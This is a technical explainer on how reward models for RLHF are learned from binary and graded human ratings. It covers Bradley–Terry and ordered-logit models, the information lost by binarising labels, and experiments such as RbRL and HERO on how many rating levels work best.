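# Learning reward models from graded and from good-or-bad human ratings

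## What does it mean for a reward model to separate rating levels?

A reward model is a function that takes an item (a text, an image, a stretch of behaviour) and returns one number, the item's reward. Developers fit it to human judgements because the qualities they care about, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to write down as a formula. Raters may choose between "good" and "bad", choose among "bad", "neutral" and "good", or use a scale from 1 to 10. The number of levels is the scale's granularity. Developers hope that a finer scale will lead the reward model to distinguish items that a coarse scale groups together. A model's separation is by how much, and how reliably, it gives higher rewards to items of a higher level than to items of a lower level. People can mean quite different things by "separation", and the differences matter for training.

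### How a reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning improves a program, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score usually comes from a fixed environment. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model takes the environment's place. When the policy is a language model, the reward model is typically another language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number.

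Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on high-quality examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which they prefer, and fit the reward model to the replies. Last, they train the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

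where x is a prompt, y an answer, and π_ref the policy before this last stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Dividing the expression for answer A by the one for answer B shows that the odds of A against B equal the starting odds times exp((r_A − r_B)/β). A reward difference (r_A − r_B) of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 4 when β is 1, and by about a million when β is 0.1. Training therefore depends on the difference between two answers' rewards, not on the reward of either answer alone.

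### What raters can report

A rating is a judgement of one item on a fixed ordered scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats it as a map from an item to a value in an agreed set, and names two common sets, {−1, 1} and the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Lambert describes a three-value scale for models that score a chain of reasoning step by step: −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct.

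Raters can also judge pairs. In a binary choice, they pick the better of two items, though some schemes allow a tie. In a graded comparison, they also say how much better it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two public datasets of this kind, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, as having seven levels, from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). The main distinction in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is between absolute judgements, which refer to one item only, and relative judgements, which compare it with another.

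Whether a label rates one answer or compares two is separate from how many levels it has, but the term "binary label" obscures this because it can mean either kind. Rating two answers "good" doesn't show which is better, and preferring A to B doesn't show whether either is good. Developers often discard part of a graded judgement through binarisation, which collapses a graded scale to two values. Lambert calls this the most common practice with such data. It loses any differences between ratings that fall in the same half of the scale.

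### The Bradley–Terry model for pairs

A choice between A and B is not yet a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It assumes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. If people prefer A in 80% of comparisons, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward difference is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A rate of 90% implies a difference of 2.20, 99% implies 4.60, and no finite difference yields 100%. Developers fit a reward model by logistic regression on reward differences, minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the data, where w is the winner and l the loser of each comparison.

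No rater reported how large the difference between two answers is, so the model has to infer it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, every annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model, which behaves much the same.) Under these assumptions, 80% means that four out of five randomly drawn annotators would pick A, and the more annotators agree, the larger the difference the model infers.

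Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that disagreement is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns both pairs the same difference, even though much more is at stake in the second.

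Another problem is that preference datasets usually contain each pair only once, so they don't show how often people prefer one item to the other. The reward model has to pool single votes over similar items. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a neural network trained with this loss recovers the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows. But their error bound grows as the preference probability nears 0 or 1, so large differences are the hardest to estimate.

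### The threshold model for single ratings

Ratings of one item need another bridge. In the threshold model (statisticians call it ordered logit) the item again has a reward r, and cut points ζ_1 < ζ_2 < … divide the reward scale into one interval per level. Then

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r).$$

Take the levels bad, neutral and good, with thresholds at −1 and 1. An item with reward 0 receives "bad" with probability 0.27, "neutral" with 0.46 and "good" with 0.27. Raise its reward to 1.5 and the probabilities become 0.08, 0.30 and 0.62. With two levels there is a single threshold, and the model reduces to ordinary binary classification. Developers need not choose the thresholds by hand, since training can estimate them along with the rewards. (Afsharrad and colleagues place such thresholds on reward differences instead, for graded comparisons.)

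### What the two models leave open

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine their rewards only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, for example, changes none of the comparisons among those answers. This is harmless for the training objective above, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. But it is a problem for matching rewards to rating levels, since a reward model can fit every comparison in the data and still give 0.3 to a good answer to one prompt and 4 to a bad answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model of this kind as "not an absolute measurement device".

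Comparing answers across prompts would put their rewards on a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, the data determine all rewards up to one shared constant if chains of wins lead from every item to every other. If raters compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, the data don't determine how the rewards for poems relate to those for code. The Bradley–Terry model allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues recommend them.

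The threshold model leaves only one constant undetermined for the whole scale, rather than one per prompt, provided that raters apply the same thresholds to every prompt. This constant is undetermined because shifting all rewards and all thresholds by the same amount changes no probability. If a rater marks poems leniently and code strictly, each prompt again has its own undetermined constant.

Neither model has a natural unit for rewards either. Both formulas fix the slope of σ, so rater noise sets the unit, and raters who disagree more will produce smaller differences for the same items. Without that noise, the data don't set a unit. If a reward model already orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further, from 0.127 to 0.018 for a pair whose difference goes from 2 to 4. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the corresponding result for thresholds on reward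 differences, where perfectly ordered data make rewards and thresholds grow without limit unless a penalty restrains them. The same algebra applies to ratings of single items, so a large gap between "neutral" and "good" may reflect only clean data and long training.

### Order, gaps and proportions

With that in mind, "the reward model separates the levels" can express three demands, each stronger than the one before.

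The weakest requirement is correct order, or order consistency, which means that a higher-rated item always gets a higher reward, whatever the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues define it relative to the true reward, so that for any two items the learned difference and the true difference must have the same sign. Equivalently, the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. They argue that a reward model needs no more than this to pick among samples, and they are right. In Best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, only the ranking affects the choice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly ordered reward model is always optimal for this kind of sampling.

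A stronger requirement is a reliable gap between adjacent levels. Rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 for bad, neutral and good are in perfect order, but at β = 1 they would barely change the policy. Multiplying all the rewards by a thousand would fix this, so the raw size of a gap means little. The gap matters relative to the spread of rewards within each level. Suppose the average good item scores 1 point above the average neutral one, and rewards within each level follow a normal distribution. A random good item then scores higher than a random neutral item almost every time if the standard deviation is 0.2, but only 64% of the time if it is 2.

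Razin and colleagues show that weak separation slows RLHF. They measure separation by reward variance, the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy is likely to give. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time training takes to raise the reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, all normalised to a common scale. One ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The true reward rose markedly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the others.

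The "true" reward was a strong reward model used in place of human judgment. With longer training, the policy learns to exploit errors in the imperfect reward models, so its improvement stalls earlier or it even gets worse. Reward variance also includes the spread within each rating level, so it doesn't exactly measure the gap between levels. A reward model could have high variance because it gives good answers randomly scattered scores.

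The strongest requirement is that the gaps in reward between rating levels have the right relative sizes. If the step from bad to neutral matters three times as much to people as the step from neutral to good, the first gap should be three times the second. Afsharrad and colleagues set this goal for graded comparisons, where the reward difference should have the correct magnitude as well as the correct sign.

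### Two policies that order cannot rank

Suppose one policy always produces neutral answers, and another produces bad and good answers with equal probability. RLHF ranks policies by expected reward, so it prefers the first policy only if the reward for a neutral answer is above the midpoint between the rewards for bad and good answers.

| Rewards for bad, neutral, good | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
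|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.5, 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both sets of rewards keep the levels in order and at least half a point apart, but a different policy scores higher under each. The steady policy scores higher exactly when the step from bad to neutral is larger than the step from neutral to good, and ordering the levels correctly doesn't determine which step is larger.

The effect persists when training can mix answers freely. If the starting policy produces bad, neutral and good answers a third of the time each, and β is 1, then the optimal policy under the rewards 0, 1.5 and 2 produces 8% bad, 35% neutral and 57% good answers. Under the rewards 0, 0.5 and 2, it produces 10%, 16% and 74%.

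The question matters because real training involves trade-offs between prompts. If a policy could give a good answer to every prompt without trade-offs, the choice between the two sets of rewards would not matter, because both put "good" on top. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through one run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They found that 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, even as the total loss fell. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units, while its rival wins on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. Counting wins puts the rival ahead two to one, though it is worse by 99.6 units overall.

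They also show that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if one equals the other times a positive constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term doesn't affect the ranking because every policy faces the same prompts. The constant scales all the gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt by the same factor. Everything else about these gaps, including their relative sizes across prompts, must be correct for the reward model to rank all policies correctly.

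Rating scales alone do not supply those proportions. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer scoring 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than one scoring 5. Even coding bad, neutral and good as 0, 1 and 2 involves a claim about what people value, as much as either row of the table does, because it makes the steady and the gambling policy exactly equal.

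## What can good-or-bad labels reveal about differences within "good" and within "bad"?

With only two levels, nobody has to decide what number to assign to "neutral". But the reward model still gives every answer its own reward, so two good answers almost never score exactly the same, and training moves the policy towards the higher-scoring one. Because both answers have the same label, the difference in their scores must come from something else, and what that is depends mostly on whether the labels contain noise.

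### Labels without noise

Suppose that raters never err or disagree, so an item receives "good" exactly when its true reward lies above a fixed cut. If 100 items are spread evenly over five levels, 20 to a level, they form 4,950 pairs. In 950 of these, both items have the same level, so graded ratings order the other 4,000. Merging levels 1–3 into "bad" and levels 4–5 into "good", as *Binary Matrix Completion Using Unobserved Entries* (2018) did with film ratings, preserves the order only of pairs with one item on each side of the cut, which leaves 60 × 40 = 2,400. The merge loses the order of 1,200 pairs inside "bad" and 400 inside "good". These are not always the closest pairs, since the merge still orders a 3 and a 4, one level apart, but no longer orders a 1 and a 3, two levels apart. More lopsided splits lose more. If 90 of the 100 items are good, the labels order only 900 pairs.

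Any reward function that puts all the good items above all the bad ones fits good-or-bad labels perfectly, even if it ranks the good items in reverse order. The loss and the model determine which of these functions training finds. The usual loss is logistic. With the cut between good and bad at r = 0, it is −log σ(r) for a good item and −log σ(−r) for a bad one, where r is the item's reward. This loss pushes a good item's reward up with strength σ(−r), which is 0.5 at r = 0, 0.12 at r = 2 and 0.018 at r = 4. It pushes a bad item's reward down with strength σ(r). If the model can separate the two classes, the gap between them keeps widening during training, as it does for perfectly ordered pairs.

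How training changes reward differences within a class depends on how the model computes rewards. If every item had its own freely adjustable reward, training would bring the rewards within a class closer together, because the lowest-scoring good items would rise fastest. For example, if two good items start at 0 and 2 and training follows the gradient in small steps, the second has reached only 4.65 by the time the first reaches 4.57, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.08. Over the same period, a bad item that starts at 0 drops to −4.57.

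Real reward models compute rewards from shared features, so gaps within a class can grow too. In the simplest case, r = wx, where x is a single feature of the answer and w is its weight. Suppose the training set contains one good answer at x = 1 and one bad answer at x = −1. A new answer at x = 3, which raters would also call good, receives a reward of 3w. With no penalty, w grows without limit during training. With a penalty of (λ/2)w² added to the average loss, w settles at 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and at 1.63 for λ = 0.1. The gap between the two good answers is 2w, so it is 6.7 with the weaker penalty and 3.3 with the stronger one, even though the training labels are the same.

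If x measures factual accuracy, the model will probably rank the more accurate of two good answers higher, and raters would agree. If x is length, the model will rank the longer answer higher whether or not anyone prefers it. When both features separate good from bad in the training data, noise-free labels don't determine which one the model should use.

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in tables of users and films. Each cell has a hidden number, roughly how much the user likes the film, and the researcher sees only whether it is above or below zero. Even if the researcher sees the sign of every cell, and each hidden number is just the product of one number for the user and one for the film, the signs don't determine the sizes, because any other user and film numbers with the same signs produce the same table of signs. The sizes remain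 undetermined even if the overall scale is known in advance.

### How disagreement reveals the reward

Davenport and colleagues prove that the hidden numbers become recoverable when random noise is added to them before the sign is taken. They compare the effect to dithering, the practice of adding noise to a signal before rounding it.

Under the threshold model with one cut at 0, an item with reward 0 receives "good" from 50% of raters, an item with reward 1 from 73%, and an item with reward 2 from 88%. Most raters call the last two items good, so a single label can't distinguish them, but the frequency of "good" across many raters can. As with comparisons, the reward model usually has to pool single ratings of similar items, which works only as well as the model captures which items are similar.

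The noise also has to depend on the reward. Suppose that raters know which items are good but carelessly press the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the item. Every good item then receives "good" with probability 0.9, whether it is barely good or superb, so no number of labels would reveal differences within the class. Davenport and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring that the probability of a positive label keeps changing with the hidden number. Disagreement between raters is useful when it arises because borderline items are harder to judge.

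Even with the right kind of noise, label frequencies stop being useful for distinguishing rewards far from the cut between good and bad. Rewards of 4 and 5 produce "good" labels in 98.2% and 99.3% of cases, a difference of about one label in a hundred, compared with 23 in a hundred for rewards of 0 and 1.

### How much one label reveals

Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about the reward r. It is the average squared slope of the label's log-probability with respect to r. If each label carries information I, an estimate of r from n independent labels has a variance of about 1/(nI), so doubling I halves the number of labels needed for a given variance.

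In the threshold model, write F_k = σ(ζ_k − r) for the probability of a rating at or below level k, with F_0 = 0 and F_K = 1 for the ends of a scale with K levels. The probability of level k is then p_k = F_k − F_{k−1}. The slope of F_k with respect to r is −F_k(1 − F_k), and so

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial r} = \frac{F_{k-1}(1-F_{k-1}) - F_k(1-F_k)}{F_k - F_{k-1}} = F_k + F_{k-1} - 1.$$

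Squaring this and averaging over the levels gives

$$I(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(1 - F_k - F_{k-1})^2.$$

With two levels and probability p of "good", the sum is (1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly, so a binary label is most informative then and provides almost no information when nearly all raters agree.

Now suppose that the cuts make all K levels equally likely for the item. Then F_k = k/K, and the formula reduces to

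$$I = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K^2}\right).$$

An infinitely fine scale would reach 1/3. Two levels give 75% of that, three give 89% and five give 96%. When raters are evenly split on an item, a finer scale helps modestly, with 100 five-level ratings worth about 128 binary ones.

That is the best case for binary labels, because the cut between good and bad is exactly at the item. The next table shows how much information one label carries for three items under three scales.

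| Reward of the item | One cut at 0 | One cut at −4 | Cuts at −3, −1, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 0.293 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.290 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.199 |

For the item at −4, the five-level scale gives about eleven times as much information as the single cut at 0. Yet one cut at −4 would give more than the scale's four cuts combined. Bad items are easier to tell apart when there is a cut near them, and a finer scale can put cuts near most items at once. Extra levels elsewhere do very little, so adding "excellent" above "good" scarcely helps to distinguish terrible items from merely bad ones.

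The cost shows up in the number of ratings. To estimate the difference between two bad items at −4 and −3 with a standard error of 0.5, half the true difference, takes roughly 315 ratings of each item with the cut at 0. With the four cuts it takes about 35. (Both figures treat the positions of the cuts as known.)

Davenport and colleagues found the same pattern for their tables. They show that keeping only the sign loses almost nothing when the hidden numbers are about as large as the noise. But their error bound for logistic noise contains the factor (1 + e^α)²/e^α, where α is the largest hidden number. This factor equals 1/(p(1 − p)) for an item at distance α from the cut, and it grows roughly like e^α. A lower bound in the same paper shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020),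 which studies models for mapping disease, likewise finds that reducing a measurement to yes or no loses the most information when nearly everyone or nearly no one counts as a case.

More careful raters can make binary labels less informative. For the item at −2, suppose the raters' noise is halved with the item and the cuts fixed. On the original scale, the information in a label with one cut at 0 falls from 0.105 to 0.071, because raters now agree almost unanimously that the item is bad. The information in a five-level label rises from 0.29 to 0.74. Training raters therefore helps much more with a graded scale, unless most items lie close to the cut.

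### Does the theory match what happens with real ratings?

Medical statisticians have argued about this for decades, because trials often rate patients on an ordered scale and then merge levels to simplify the analysis. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (2022) cites a result by Armstrong and Sloan that merging raises the variance of the estimated treatment effect by 25–50% compared with analysing the full scale. The formula above gives a figure in this range. Merging five equally likely levels into two groups, 1–3 and 4–5, lowers the information from 0.32 to 0.24, which raises the variance by 33%.

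All of this assumes that a single number r moves every boundary together. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) simulated trials with and without that property. Every way of splitting the scale in two detected the treatment effect less often than the full scale did when the assumption held, but a well-placed split could do better when it failed, for example when the treatment made the worst outcome rarer and all the others slightly more common. An equivalent for language models would be a change that prevents dangerous answers but leaves the quality of other answers unchanged. A label that only separates dangerous from safe answers may detect such a change better than a five-point quality score.

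Davenport and colleagues compared binary and graded data directly, using film ratings from 1 to 5. They reduced each rating to a single bit and fitted their model to the result, then gave a standard matrix completion method the original ratings. The binary approach did significantly better, which surprised them and seems to count against finer scales.

But the comparison changes both the number of rating levels and the model of how ratings arise. Standard matrix completion treats ratings as noisy measurements on an ordinary number line, so it assumes equal steps between levels and takes a 5 to mean a hidden value close to 5. Davenport and colleagues criticise this assumption, since someone who gives a 5 may like the film far more than the scale can express. Their binary method properly models how a hidden value becomes a label. A fair comparison would test it against a threshold model on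 all five levels. The result does suggest that a badly chosen loss can waste more information than merging the levels does.

Film data also make it hard to check differences inside a class, because nobody knows the hidden values. *Binary Matrix Completion Using Unobserved Entries* therefore scored its predictions only by whether they fell on the correct side of the cut. It also broke the errors down by original rating, which reward model developers could do with little effort. If a model trained on merged labels misclassifies 3s as good far more often than it does 1s, it has probably learned something about the order inside "bad".

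*Tag-Aware Ordinal Sparse Factor Analysis for Learning and Content Analytics* (Lan, Studer and colleagues, 2014) extends a model of right and wrong exam answers to partial credit. On real student data, the extended model predicted missing grades better than the original. Some of the improvement may come from the topic tags that the extension also used, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer grades either.

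With two grades and one boundary at 0, they set the noise level to 1 because the labels supply no other unit. With three or more grades and boundaries at fixed positions, they estimate the noise level from the data, using the width of a level as the unit. Graded labels can therefore show how consistent raters are relative to the width of a level, while good-or-bad labels cannot, because a single boundary doesn't define a width.

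### Making good and bad labels out of comparisons

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Sun and colleagues build reward models from binary labels that they derive from ordinary comparisons. They label the winner of each pair 1 and the loser 0, then train an off-the-shelf classifier to predict each item's label from that item alone. The reward is the classifier's log-odds.

Their justification is order consistency. The ideal definition depends on the true reward, which nobody observes, so they replace it with one that developers can measure, the probability that the model orders a pair the same way as the annotator. This is reasonable if annotators are mostly right. Suppose that, among pairs with a given true difference, annotators order 90% correctly and the model agrees with them on 95%. The model must then order at least 85% correctly, because it can be wrong only where the annotators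 are wrong or where it disagrees with them. Sun and colleagues prove a looser bound, which gives 77% for these figures. For nearly equal items, the annotators are close to guessing and the guarantee becomes useless.

In a comparison, the labels 1 and 0 mean "won" and "lost" rather than "good" and "bad", so they can reveal differences within each class. A fixed good-or-bad scale uses the same threshold for every answer, whereas in a comparison the threshold depends on the opponent. An excellent answer that beats every weak opponent can still lose to another excellent one, so its win rate helps show how excellent it is.

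From this, the classifier gets the order of the rewards right, but not the gaps between them. For example, if opponents have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 with equal probability and the Bradley–Terry model holds, items with true rewards of 0, 2 and 4 win 50%, 79% and 95% of their comparisons. Their log-odds are 0, 1.31 and 3.02, so two equal reward gaps of 2 become log-odds gaps of 1.31 and 1.71. In general, Sun and colleagues prove only that the log-odds are at least the true reward minus a constant.

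If answers are compared only with others to the same prompt, the classifier may also rank a decent answer above an excellent one, unless it can tell from the prompt how good the other answers were. A decent answer wins nearly always against terrible ones, while an excellent answer wins half the time against other excellent ones.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 experiments. Three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without extra fine-tuning, wrote answers to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. A strong existing reward model stood in for the human annotator. It preferred the better answer with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in reward and β here measures the annotator's precision. β ranged from 0.5 to 10, which made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong.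 The number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000.

They trained three kinds of reward model on these data: a Bradley–Terry model and a classifier that both used a small neural network, and a classifier made of decision trees. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the stand-in annotator scored the choice. The classifiers generally scored higher, and their scores fell less as the labels got worse, but the Bradley–Terry model scored higher when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With the precision fixed at 1, the classifiers scored higher at every amount of data.

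The result is surprising because σ(βΔr) is exactly the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The classifiers' advantage can't come from a flaw in that assumption, so it presumably comes from how the models behave with limited, noisy training data. The experiments also don't test whether the gaps between rewards were right, because picking the best of 500 uses only the ranking.

Sun and colleagues also varied which answers they paired. From ten ranked answers to a prompt, they took either the two in the middle or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the chosen answers. Comparing answers to different prompts helped a great deal with these pairs, but much less with the best-and-worst pairs. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt were about as similar as the middle-ranked ones, so the middle-ranked setting is close to normal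 practice.

This is consistent with p(1 − p) being largest for equal items, because that formula measures information about the difference between two particular items, while a reward model has to learn how much a feature is worth in general. If r = wx, a comparison's information about w is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in x. Two nearly identical answers therefore contribute almost nothing, however evenly annotators split. For a given w, the product peaks at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. At a difference of 0.5, it is only 13% of the peak. The same holds for single ratings, where items very close to the cut provide a lot of information about their own reward but little about the weight of a feature.

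### Learned gradation in image generation

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct test of whether distinguishing among good outputs helps a policy. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with very little human feedback. In each round, an evaluator marks every image in a batch as good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones.

A small network then learns to represent each image as a vector. Its training loss pulls good images closer to the best image than bad images are, by a fixed margin. The reward of an image is the similarity between its vector and that of the best image, so it varies continuously. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the image generator to produce images with higher rewards.

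Hiranaka and colleagues compared several rewards on one prompt, a narcissus by a spring with its reflection in the water. They used 512 labels for each version and judged 200 images from each resulting generator.

| Reward | Successful images |
|---|---|
| 1 for good or best, 0 for bad | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good image, without the learned network | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good image, with the learned network | 82% |
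| Similarity to the best image, with the learned network | 91% |

Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that the continuous reward performs better because it distinguishes good images that are nearly the best from those that are barely good. The gap of 13 percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of 200 images, where chance would typically account for 3 or 4 points. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. On two other prompts, the full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points across three runs, though for the narcissus prompt it was less than 1.

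The middle rows of the table suggest a narrower explanation. A continuous reward computed from the generator's own image representation did no better than 1s and 0s. The learned network added a few points, and most of the improvement came from measuring similarity to the single best image. Choosing that image is an extra human judgement, which the 1-or-0 reward does not use. In effect, the evaluator used a three-level scale with one image on the top level, so the experiment compares binary labels with slightly richer ones.

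The rest of the gradation came from the network's features, as in the noise-free case. The training loss doesn't determine which of two ordinary good images should lie closer to the best one. An image may score higher because it is a better picture of a narcissus, or because it shares a background colour with the evaluator's favourite. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking evaluators to rank the good images would.

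## How are rewards learned from graded ratings of single items, and how many levels work best?

When raters use more levels than good and bad, the training loss must turn each level, such as "neutral", into a target for the reward. Different losses space the levels differently. Most experiments on the number of levels use simulated robots. Their environments have a built-in reward, so researchers can generate ratings from it and later use it to score the trained robot.

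### Rating-based reinforcement learning, step by step

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as RbRL. A rater watches a short clip of a robot's behaviour and gives it one of n levels, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The reward model scores every moment of the clip, and the discounted sum of these scores is the clip's return R, which plays the part of the item's reward in the earlier formulas. RbRL rescales the returns of all rated clips so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

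$$\tilde R = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

It then places thresholds 0 = B_0 ≤ B_1 ≤ … ≤ B_n = 1 on this scale so that the number of clips in each interval matches the number of ratings at that level. Suppose a rater called five clips bad, three neutral and two good, and the model's rescaled returns are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. B_1 goes halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, at 0.35, and B_2 halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.7. A stricter rater would produce higher thresholds. Only the counts have to match, so the five clips below B_1 need not be the five the rater called bad.

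Correcting such mismatches is the job of the loss. RbRL gives level i the probability

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}},$$

where k stands for how consistent the rater is. The loss is the cross-entropy, which adds up −log Q_i over all clips, with i the level that the rater chose.

The formula becomes easier to read after dividing the probabilities of two adjacent levels:

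$$\log\frac{Q_i}{Q_{i-1}} = k\,(\tilde R - B_i)(B_{i+1} - B_{i-1}).$$

Two neighbouring levels are equally likely at the threshold between them. Their log-odds change linearly with distance from that threshold, with a slope of k times the combined width of the two levels. In the example, with k = 30, a clip at 0.5 is bad with probability 0.04, neutral with probability 0.94 and good with probability 0.02. The clip adds 0.06 to the loss if the rater called it neutral and 3.96 if the rater called it good.

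With two levels, the combined width is 1 and the formula reduces to log(Q_1/Q_0) = k(R̃ − B_1). This is logistic regression, so two-level RbRL is the good-or-bad classifier from the previous section with a rescaled reward and a moving threshold.

The effect of k depends on the number of levels. If n levels have equal width, a clip at the centre of its level has log-odds of k/n² of being rated at that level rather than a neighbouring one. For k = 30, the log-odds are 7.5 with two levels, 0.83 with six and 0.47 with eight, and the last is equivalent to odds of only 1.6 to 1. An experiment that adds levels and keeps k fixed therefore also makes the model treat raters as less sure of each level.

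### Do returns gather in the middle of each level?

White and colleagues state that a level's probability is highest when the return is midway between the level's two thresholds. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) criticise RbRL for this in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, because it would mean that RbRL pushes all clips in a level towards the same return and erases the differences among them.

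The algebra supports this only for the inner levels. Multiplying out the exponent of Q_i gives a term −kR̃² that is the same for every level and cancels. With the remaining terms, the loss pushes the return of a clip rated i with strength 2k(m_i − m̄), where m_i is the midpoint of level i and m̄ is the average midpoint, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This average is always below the highest midpoint, so clips on the top level keep moving up until they reach 1. Clips on the bottom level move down to 0 in the same way.

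White and colleagues illustrate their claim with five equal levels and k = 30. The top level has probability 0.76 at its midpoint (0.9) and 0.92 at the end of the scale. For the second level, between 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is lowest at 0.298, practically the midpoint. With two levels there are no inner levels, so the claim fails altogether.

Either way, clips rated at the same level end up with similar predicted returns if the loss can move each return freely and the ratings contain no noise. Rater noise changes this, as it did for good-or-bad labels. If raters choose levels with the probabilities Q_i, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted returns match the true returns, including their differences within a level.

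The loss also affects the gaps between levels. Suppose training has given all bad clips a return of 0, all good clips 1 and all neutral clips some value c in between. The thresholds are then c/2 and (1 + c)/2, and the gradient on the neutral clips' returns is zero at c = 0.5. With k = 30, training moves c back to 0.5 from any other value. RbRL therefore tends to place neutral clips exactly halfway, even if the rater considers the two steps unequal. With k = 1, any deviation from 0.5 grows until the neutral clips have the same return as either the good or the bad clips. Real reward models compute returns from shared features and may not reach either result, but the loss moves them in that direction.

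### Experiments with two to eight levels

White and colleagues first tested the number of levels with simulated ratings. They divided the full possible range of a clip's true reward into equal parts and rated each clip by the part its reward fell into. They collected 1,000 ratings for Walker, a two-legged robot, and 2,000 for Quadruped, a four-legged one, with ten runs per setting. In Walker, more levels gave better policies, and five or six levels beat learning from pairwise preferences. In Quadruped, two and three levels beat preferences, but performance fell as they added more levels.

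The decline on Quadruped must come from the loss function, the rest of the training or chance, because the finer ratings carried no less information. Six equal levels have thresholds at every sixth of the range, including the thresholds for two levels and for three. Since the simulated rater makes no errors, merging levels would recover the two-level ratings exactly. White and colleagues suspect that the simulated rater's evenly spaced thresholds caused the decline.

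White and colleagues then had one author rate real clips of Cheetah, a running robot, on scales of two to eight levels, with three runs for each scale. Scales with three to seven levels gave better policies than scales with two or eight. They think eight levels are too many for a rater to give each a distinct meaning. That is plausible, but the loss may also have contributed if k stayed the same on every scale. With only three runs per scale and one rater, who helped design the method, the experiment can't show whether any number of levels from three to seven is better than the others.

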